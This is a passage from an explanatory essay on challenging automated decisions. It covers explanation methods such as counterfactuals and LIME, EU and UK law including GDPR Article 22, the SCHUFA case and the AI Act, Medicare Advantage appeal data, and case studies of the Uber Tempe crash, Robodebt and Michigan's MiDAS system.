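- Lend if the true facts make repayment likely enough: p(x) > τ
- Lend if the model and the file say so, which is what the bank actually does: p̂(x̃) > τ

Freiesleben and colleagues use these rules to define four levels of contestability, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar applicant | LIME, combined with a sound expectation |
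| Somewhere contestability | The model's decision is wrong for some similar applicant | Counterfactual explanations or Anchors, combined with a sound expectation |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision about this applicant is wrong, given the true facts of the kinds considered | Disagreement between equally good models, or wrong data |
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what this applicant would actually do | Overlooked facts that overrule the prediction |

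At the two weaker levels, the "similar applicant" may be the person herself, but the evidence does not establish this. Nearly every model makes some errors, so the bank can admit one and still stand by its refusal.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an application that would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a safer borrower. Two applications so alike presumably deserve the same answer, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. But the error may be the approval of the larger loan. The applicant would then have found a real fault in the model, even though it was right to refuse her.

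In one of their constructed examples, a bank wants to lend to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves those whose true chance is between about 25% and 75%. The model refuses an applicant with a 20% chance, which is correct by the bank's own standard. A counterfactual would compare her with someone just over 25%, whom the model wrongly approves. The comparison makes her refusal look arbitrary, although the mistake is the other person's approval.

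LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. It makes many small changes to an application, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight, so a larger request improved the estimate. This suggests that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are wrong, but wrong estimates don't always produce wrong decisions. If a model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 90% when it is really 55%, a bank with a 50% threshold is still right to lend.

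A third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's answer for similar applicants, such as a long loan combined with a nearly empty current account. An applicant may reply that her savings should have outweighed those facts. Here too, she shows at most that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

All of this assumes the applicant's expectations are sound, and often they aren't. A bank has a good legal reason to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old. Earning more does not always make repayment more likely, because a very high income can come with irregular self-employment.

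The German example also came from a deliberately overfitted model, which was right about 68% of the time. Since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The example shows that such absurdities are possible, but not how common they are in the models banks use.

How much this matters depends on what the evidence is used for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. If a refusal turns into an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more, that should surely be enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues show only that it isn't enough to overturn the refusal.

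Discrimination is a more important exception, and their analysis deliberately leaves it aside. If a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical white applicant, the refused applicant doesn't have to prove that she would repay. Her complaint is that her race affected the result, and the counterfactual is direct evidence of that. She can have good grounds for a challenge even if the model's prediction about her is accurate.

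### Three stronger kinds of evidence

The first kind that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend is disagreement between equally good models. Developers can usually train many models that perform about equally well overall, and which one they use depends partly on arbitrary settings, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose Aisha's file is correct after all, and the bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. If the facts warrant a loan, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

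This result measures how unreliable the bank's procedure is for Aisha, but it does not establish a 40% chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If her actual circumstances don't warrant a loan, the bank happened to pick one of the 60 models that classified her correctly. She can show that the answer depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a strong reason for a person to look at her application but a weaker reason to approve it. Even if all 100 models had agreed, they could still be wrong, since models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

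A decision is much easier to challenge when it was based on wrong data about the person. Aisha's real file contains a debt she has repaid. If the bank's model approves her once someone enters the right figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. Other applicants might find an outdated job on their file, or a court record belonging to someone with the same name. To use this kind of evidence, people need to see the data the system used and find out what it would have decided with the correct data.

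A counterfactual explanation could also have exposed Aisha's problem, but only by luck. If the bank had told her that it approves people below 40%, she could have worked out that she was already at 36%, but it could just as truthfully have told her about the deposit instead. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that the bank ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date. This costs little and would catch many errors that a sophisticated explanation might miss.

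The last kind is evidence that the model did not use and that is strong enough to override its prediction. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes, earlier drafts and a version history. The flag may have been reasonable based on the finished text alone, but the drafts show that the student wrote it. Similarly, a mortgage applicant could produce a signed contract for a better-paid job.

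People may not recognise such evidence even when they have it. Huang and Grote describe a hospital model that rates a man at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern makes sense in general because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But this man has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. To see that the pattern probably doesn't apply to him, he has to know about the diet, the disorder and the link between them.

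Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision maker weighs all of them perfectly, which real reviewers can't do. No bank has a model for everything an applicant might send in, so somebody has to judge how much a job contract changes her chance of repaying. Applicants will also send in only the facts that help them, and a reviewer who forgets this will approve too many people. It would still be unreasonable to ignore the student's drafts because another student might have hidden something.

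### Letting people question the model

Someone who suspects a particular problem with a decision could test for it if the organisation let her change the model's inputs and see whether the decision changed. Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose a limited number of these counterfactuals themselves. Their main example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. A lawsuit argued that the tests screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Under the proposal, Behm could check whether a better test result would have got him an interview, then change his race in the application and check again. Because he would choose what to test, it would no longer be enough for the company to tell him that a doctorate would have helped.

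It would be hard to supply every relevant counterfactual automatically, because features can matter in combination. For example, a model might reject a nonwhite woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a nonwhite man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two yes-or-no features, there are three possible changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. The applicant knows her own circumstances, so it makes sense to let her choose which changes to test.

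The number of questions has to stay limited, though, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the company's model or infer private information about the people in its data. Understanding how a model decides also helps people manipulate it, and Huang and Grote note that already privileged people are better placed to do so. But people who are allowed only a few questions may waste them, and Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test.

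Huang and Grote would provide case workers who know the law, the subject and the model's past failures. A good case worker would ask about Behm's health and work history before suggesting a question for the model, much as a doctor asks about a patient's habits before ordering a test. This makes the proposal much more expensive, when counterfactual explanations were attractive because they are cheap. The expense may well be worth it for a benefits refusal or a mortgage. In Aisha's case, however, a look at her own file would help more than any number of questions to the model.

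### Contesting a tool while using it

Researchers also use "contestability" for challenges made before a decision. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) notes that accounts of contestation vary in who contests, what they contest and when. The person contesting may be a claimant who disputes a finished decision or a doctor who questions a tool's output while still deciding.

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues introduced the term "contestability" in *Designing contestability* (2017) as a design principle for a tool that assesses psychotherapists. They wanted therapists to be able to trace a score to the evidence behind it and record their disagreement. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan applied the idea to professionals more widely, especially lawyers who use software to sort documents in litigation, in *Shaping Our Tools*, posted as a working paper in 2019. They contrast contestable systems with approaches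 that leave disagreement to appeals and other procedures outside the system. They think lawyers should be able to question and correct the software as part of ordinary work. They describe this as a research agenda and acknowledge that findings are mixed on whether explanations improve decisions.

Contestability, in the sense of a professional being able to question a tool's output, is closely related to complacency because questioning an output is a way of checking it. A tool whose reasoning is easier to inspect takes less effort to check, and each check may be more likely to find an error, so the professional has more reason to check. The right to appeal belongs to the person affected by the decision and begins after the professional has finished, however carefully he or she checked. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposes separate terms, with "designing for contestability" for tools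 that experts can question and "designing for contestation" for giving affected people the means to appeal.

Recent medical studies closely link clinicians' ability to challenge an AI system with knowing when to rely on it. *CHORAL* (2026) compared two AI systems that help clinicians interpret patients' health data, one with a single agent and one with several. Clinicians rated the multi-agent system higher for helping them find grounds to challenge its judgement (5.07 against 4.45). They also rated it half a point higher for helping them tell which parts of the output to rely on and which to check. These ratings measure how well supported the clinicians felt, and people who feel able to challenge a system may still accept its mistakes.

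In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians often examined the patient data behind the AI's output. Clinicians challenged the AI most when a case was ambiguous or when missing something would have serious consequences. This is roughly how calibrated reliance should look, but it gives the patient no way to dispute the result.

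The psychotherapy tool is unusual because one person may need both kinds of contestability. The therapist is both the expert using the system and the person it judges (*Conceptualising Contestability*, 2021). Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, studied the attitudes of 21 counsellors towards a system of this type, which scores recorded sessions by counting things such as open questions and unsolicited advice. When a therapist uses her score for training, she can ignore a bad one if she can open the recording and see which sentence the system misclassified. If her manager uses the same score to set her pay, she also needs somebody with the authority to change his decision.

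## Do existing rights of challenge work in practice?

The best-known legal right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The article covers decisions that an organisation bases solely on automated processing of personal data and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing a mortgage or a disability benefit would normally qualify. Freiesleben and colleagues read the article as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation can leave such a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it.

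An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but this phrase comes from recital 71 in the preamble, which guides interpretation and can't create a right by itself.

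Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the invented benefits office, an officer signs every refusal. If his signature makes the decision a human one, the claimant whose form the software misread has no right under Article 22 to contest it, even though the software assessed the evidence and recommended the outcome. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that calls for meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who signs forty recommendations unread should therefore not take them outside Article 22. But the claimant can't see whether he opened her file, and the office keeps the log that would show it. Her position would be weaker still if he had opened the form, read "20 metres" and deferred to the software anyway, because he would then have taken some real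 part in the decision.

The less well-known GDPR rights to access and correct personal data apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. Suppose Aisha's bank, which refused her a mortgage because of a car loan she had already repaid, were in the EU. She could demand a copy of her data and make the bank correct the error, even if a loan officer had spent an hour on her application. Since the bank relied on wrong data, these rights may help her more than Article 22. But the bank would not have to reconsider its decision after correcting the data, and a new application might come too late for the house she wanted.

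### When a score settles the outcome

The gap in Article 22 is wider when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a loan to a consumer, known in court papers as OQ, because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase some data. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that scoring was not decision-making, because any harm came from the independent decisions of the businesses that used its scores.

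The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA case, 2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the Court's reasons: a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22. If the score were treated that way, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to the applicant despite knowing how it worked, and the bank would be answerable for the refusal without having that knowledge.

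This narrows the gap, because a loan officer's signature no longer protects the credit agency if the officer nearly always follows the score. But a lender that weighs the score alongside payslips and bank statements may not draw strongly on it, and an applicant can't easily find out how much weight the score carried.

It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning extends to an organisation that runs its own software. The officers in the benefits office follow nearly every recommendation, much as the bank followed SCHUFA's scores. But the office both runs the software and makes the decisions, so the claimant doesn't face two organisations that can each say the other is responsible, and part of the Court's argument doesn't apply. According to Michalsons, OQ did not win outright either, because the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed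 this kind of scoring.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A later case concerned what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found, in a final ruling, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. She then asked another court to enforce the ruling, but that court did not know what the company had to do in practice and referred the question to the CJEU.

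In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that a credit-scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, stresses that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough. A complicated formula would not be enough either, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company thinks the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

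Knowing which data the system used would help Aisha a great deal, because she would see the car loan. However, the Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That would be a counterfactual explanation, so the bank might be able to comply by telling her about the larger deposit instead.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue for reading the GDPR more generously, so that the right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how the organisation reached its decision. An applicant might then learn that equally good models disagreed about her. They also go further than any judgment described here, suggesting that if an organisation can't give people enough support to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

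CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce a legal right. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022 and received the answers three years later, by which time CK had already had to win one final ruling. The reference in the SCHUFA case took more than two years. Very few people would go to this much trouble over a €10 phone contract. Later applicants can still quote the judgments in a letter instead of starting a lawsuit, if they know the judgments exist.

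### An explanation without a right to contest

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the decisions that Article 22 misses. Its Article 86 applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation using an AI system, makes a decision based on the system's output, whether or not a person also took part. The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

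The claimant would still have this right if an officer had signed the refusal, and a proper account of the system's role should show that software had read her form. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation. It doesn't require the office to hear her, look at the form again or reverse the refusal. To challenge the decision, she would have to use whatever appeal national benefits law provides, and a bank customer might have no such appeal.

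Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the GDPR already requires some form of explanation for solely automated decisions. Article 86 therefore matters most when a human takes part in the decision, which is also when the GDPR's right to contest is least likely to apply. Someone affected by such a decision may be entitled to learn why it was wrong but not to have it reconsidered.

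Article 26(11) of the Act, in the version on the AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*, also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. A short line in the refusal letter might be enough, and for many people it would be the first sign that they had something to ask about.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

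Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These rules include all of Article 26, and therefore the duty to inform people, but not the other article. The reasons given were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

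Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, in which Article 86 keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On paper, people have had a right to an explanation since August, 16 months before anyone has to tell them that a system is involved.

People affected by AI-assisted decisions probably can't yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the article's reach follows the timetable for high-risk systems and so begins in December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a bank can argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk. One could reply that Article 86 refers to the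 list in Annex III, which already exists.

The Omnibus's own transitional rule makes that reply hard to defend. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new starting date of December 2027, the Act applies to the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every system in use in December 2026 will have been on the market before then. The Act's outright prohibitions still apply to these systems, but it is difficult to see which of them Article 86 could reach today.

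The same rule will limit both rights after 2027. Read literally, it would let a bank keep using an old scoring system without ever telling applicants about it or explaining its role, as long as nobody significantly changed the design. Suppliers can also keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Suppliers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for those authorities comply, so a benefits claimant may have to wait almost four more years.

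A separate Commission proposal, published in November 2025, would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The change would make full automation easier to justify, but it would keep the word "solely", so the problem of the officer's signature would remain.

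This proposal is not law, so the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes after the AI amendments took effect. The consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027, according to its guide for businesses, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

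### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most solely automated decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the medical evidence in a disability claim.

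The UK Act also defines a "solely" automated decision as one in which no human was meaningfully involved. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. The definition is roughly what European authorities say in guidance, but it has the force of statute. It would count against an officer who signs without reading the claimant's form, though the claimant would still have to find out that he hadn't read it. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test stricter or looser.

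American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some narrower rules avoid its main weakness. One set governs Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorization. Since January 2026, a 2024 federal rule has required insurers to answer standard requests within seven days and give a specific reason for any refusal. Electronic systems for handling requests are due in January 2027. An earlier rule stops insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, the version run directly by the government. A patient can appeal to the insurer, which must pass the case to an independent reviewer if it upholds its refusal.

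None of this depends on whether software or a person made the decision. A patient can appeal without proving that the insurer's doctor never opened her records.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the affected person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Human intervention, a chance to respond, a right to contest | In force; amendments under negotiation |
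| AI Act Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | An explanation | Formally applies, but probably has no practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | Made or assisted by a listed high-risk system | Notice that the organisation uses the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention, a right to contest | In force |
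| US rules for Medicare Advantage | Any refusal of prior authorization | A reason, an appeal and independent review | In force; electronic systems due in January 2027 |

### Four out of five appeals succeed, but few people appeal

Medicare Advantage also has unusually good data on how often people use a right to appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses what insurers reported to the government. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Only 11.5% of these denials led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials, at least in part.

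These figures describe an appeals process and provide little evidence about AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't show which denials involved it or which treatments the insurers refused. The government is testing the collection of more detailed figures and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

A low rate of appeal would make sense if most appeals failed. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, came closer to this in 2022, when 6.4% of denials were appealed and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. In Medicare Advantage, appeals have usually succeeded, yet nearly nine denials in ten go unchallenged. The later steps of a challenge seem to work, since somebody hears the appeal and can reverse the denial, but most people never get that far. Some may not know that they can appeal, or may assume that it is hopeless. Others will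 be too ill to deal with the paperwork, or have a doctor whose office has no time for it.

The people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so we can't assume that 80.7% of the unchallenged denials were wrong too. But even if appeals would have reversed only one in ten of the 3.6 million unchallenged denials, that would be about 360,000, nearly as many as the 380,000 that insurers did reverse.

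The trend over time suggests that the selection of strong cases for appeal does not fully explain the high success rate. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and about four in five appeals or more succeeded throughout. If only the strongest cases had been worth appealing in 2019, the additional appeals would probably have failed more often. But the denials may also have changed over those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

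A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. If the doctor supplies it on appeal, both the denial and the reversal can be correct. The patient has still waited longer for care, but a better request form might help more than a better appeals process. An insurer may also reverse a denial because paying for a cheap treatment costs less than contesting the appeal. The figures also include partial reversals among the successes.

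Some patients who don't appeal may have found another way to get treated. Their doctor might send a new request with the missing document, or choose a different treatment that needs no approval. These patients would look the same in the data as those who gave up.

Differences between insurers make a single explanation less likely. Patients of Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, while CVS Health patients appealed 19.9% of denials. Centene refused 12.3% of requests, then reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. Centene's first decisions are unlikely to have nearly all been sound on the information it had, unless its request process is remarkably bad at collecting documents.

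Estimating how many unchallenged denials are wrong requires a sample that patients did not select. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed such a sample, drawn from denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80.7% success rate of appeals, as one would expect if people mostly appeal strong cases or add documents when they appeal. The sample was small, and the rules have changed since. But if the same share applied to 2024, about 530,000 denials would have been wrong, and at least 150,000 of those would have stood even if every successful appeal that year had corrected a wrong denial.

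## Can one failure occur without the other two?

The Medicare Advantage figures show that few patients challenge a denial, but not whether the insurers' staff had read the medical records or could have judged them without software. Official investigators and lawyers have examined four other cases in much more detail, so each case can be checked for all three failures. Each failure can be found present, absent or unknown. A finding of "absent" needs evidence just as "present" does, because a failure that nobody looked for may still have occurred.

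### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It stopped using her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent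 collision. Uber had designed it to wait one second at that point, in case the alarm was false, and then not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, which left the operator as the only remaining safeguard.

A camera inside the car showed that the driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

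Complacency was present, and the evidence for it is unusually good. Dekker's charge of circular reasoning doesn't apply, because the camera would have shown the operator looking away for a third of the trip even if nobody had crossed the road. She also had good reason to watch the road, since the software was still in development and a mistake could kill someone.

The company was complacent about its operators too. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed the recordings from inside the cars, even though its few reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones.

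Deskilling did not cause the crash. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed a three-week training course and had supervised the car on the same route 73 times. Nobody measured whether nine months of supervising had made her a worse driver, but better driving skills would not have helped her avoid someone she didn't see.

Loss of contestability did not apply, because nobody had made a decision about the pedestrian that she could have asked them to reconsider. A lawsuit by her family could bring only compensation. This differs from a case in which a challenge was possible and worked.

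### Debts that people had to disprove

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on its central method in November 2019. The main official account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), based on a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses.

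The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two figures differed, the person had to explain why online. If she didn't reply, or her explanation didn't resolve the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. It then recalculated her benefits as if she had earned that average every fortnight.

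Suppose a woman was unemployed and claimed benefits for the first half of a year, then earned A$26,000 in the second half and claimed nothing. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so she was entitled to every payment. But the software would average her earnings over all 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work, and record benefits she had properly received as a debt.

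Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and its projected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the first online phase (2016 to early 2017).

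Complacency was therefore absent from the handling of individual debts in that phase, because no officer had the job of checking them. Even if the whole department is treated as the operator, its officials were ignoring or hiding a problem more than failing to notice one. The department did launch the online system without properly evaluating its trials, but its leaders already had good evidence that averaging was unreliable. In 2014, the department's own analysis had compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95% of them differed, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The department's lawyers and officials also went to some lengths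 to avoid getting clear legal advice.

Warnings from staff are also some evidence against deskilling, at least at the start. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who told the Commission that colleagues had recognised averaging as unfair and illegal "from day one". Officers who could see this still understood how to establish a debt. Whether the department lost that ability later is unknown, because a public inquiry doesn't test anyone's skill. When the online system proved unworkable, the department brought in many short-term and agency workers, who may never have learned to investigate a discrepancy.

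Contestability was lost at almost every step. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 trials, about 60% of recipients did not respond, and letters to former claimants could easily go to old addresses. People who did respond might have to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people in the online phase had received debts based on averaging, 76% of those subject to it. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

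In Australia, tribunal members set aside some people's debts because averaging alone could not prove what those people had earned. According to the Commission, the department corrected the individual debts as the tribunal directed but otherwise ignored the decisions, whereas Citron hoped that one person's successful challenge would lead an agency to correct the fault for everyone. The decisions were easier to ignore because nobody published rulings from the tribunal's first level. The government gave up averaging as sole proof of a debt only after two people had taken it to the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

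Robodebt's online phase is therefore good evidence that people can lose the ability to contest decisions without any complacency among caseworkers. It is weaker evidence that this can happen without deskilling, because we know only that some officers had the skill when the scheme began.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) screened for unemployment benefit fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it decided many cases without human involvement. Testimony on the Maryland General Assembly's website describes a penalty of 400% of the amount in question, which the state could collect from people's wages and tax refunds.

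The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency later re-examined 62,784 of these fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. People could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the cases, they had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud.

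These figures don't show that involving an investigator halved the error rate, because the computer may have referred a different kind of case to investigators. The 44% also doesn't measure how often investigators failed to check. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down 6,872 reversals among cases where staff had played a part.

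| Reason for reversal | Share | Could a careful investigator have avoided the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Only by departing from the agency's method |
| The claimant later supplied new information | 15% | Perhaps, by contacting the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Perhaps, by waiting |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
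| A tribunal sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

The most common mistake was similar to the one in Robodebt. The agency spread a person's wages for three months evenly over the weeks and concluded that the person had worked in weeks for which they had claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator could have read every page of a file, applied the agency's method correctly and still confirmed a false accusation. Complacency is a more natural explanation for the 5% of cases without an overpayment, because benefit fraud requires one and an investigator who looked should have noticed that it was missing. But some investigators may have looked and made a mistake. Complacency among MiDAS investigators is therefore possible, but most of the errors can be explained without it.

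The case clearly involved a loss of contestability. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Claimants who sued alleged that the agency had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer used. According to Government Technology, some accusations concerned benefits from as far back as 2007, so many people would have had little reason to expect a message.

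Northern Express (2025) describes a woman who fought her case for a year and a half and did not learn the details of the accusation until the end. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she earned in each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She could have explained the mismatch in a minute if somebody had told her about it.

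Unlike the Medicare Advantage data, the Michigan review also shows how many unchallenged decisions were wrong. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The agency itself reversed about 70% of the cases that nobody appealed, so the lack of an appeal was almost no evidence that a fraud finding was right.

Whether deskilling occurred is unknown. According to press reports, the agency cut about a third of its staff, more than 400 people, around the time it introduced MiDAS. It may well have lost skills with them, but it may also have kept the skills and had too few people to use them. *Government Technology* mentions a report from September 2014 in which old cases made up a third of the agency's workload, which suggests that staff were short of time. The agency reviewed more than 60,000 findings in 2016 and 2017, but that doesn't prove much about its skill, because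 reviewers reversed many findings under a simple rule that an accusation was dropped unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages.

### Deference by instruction

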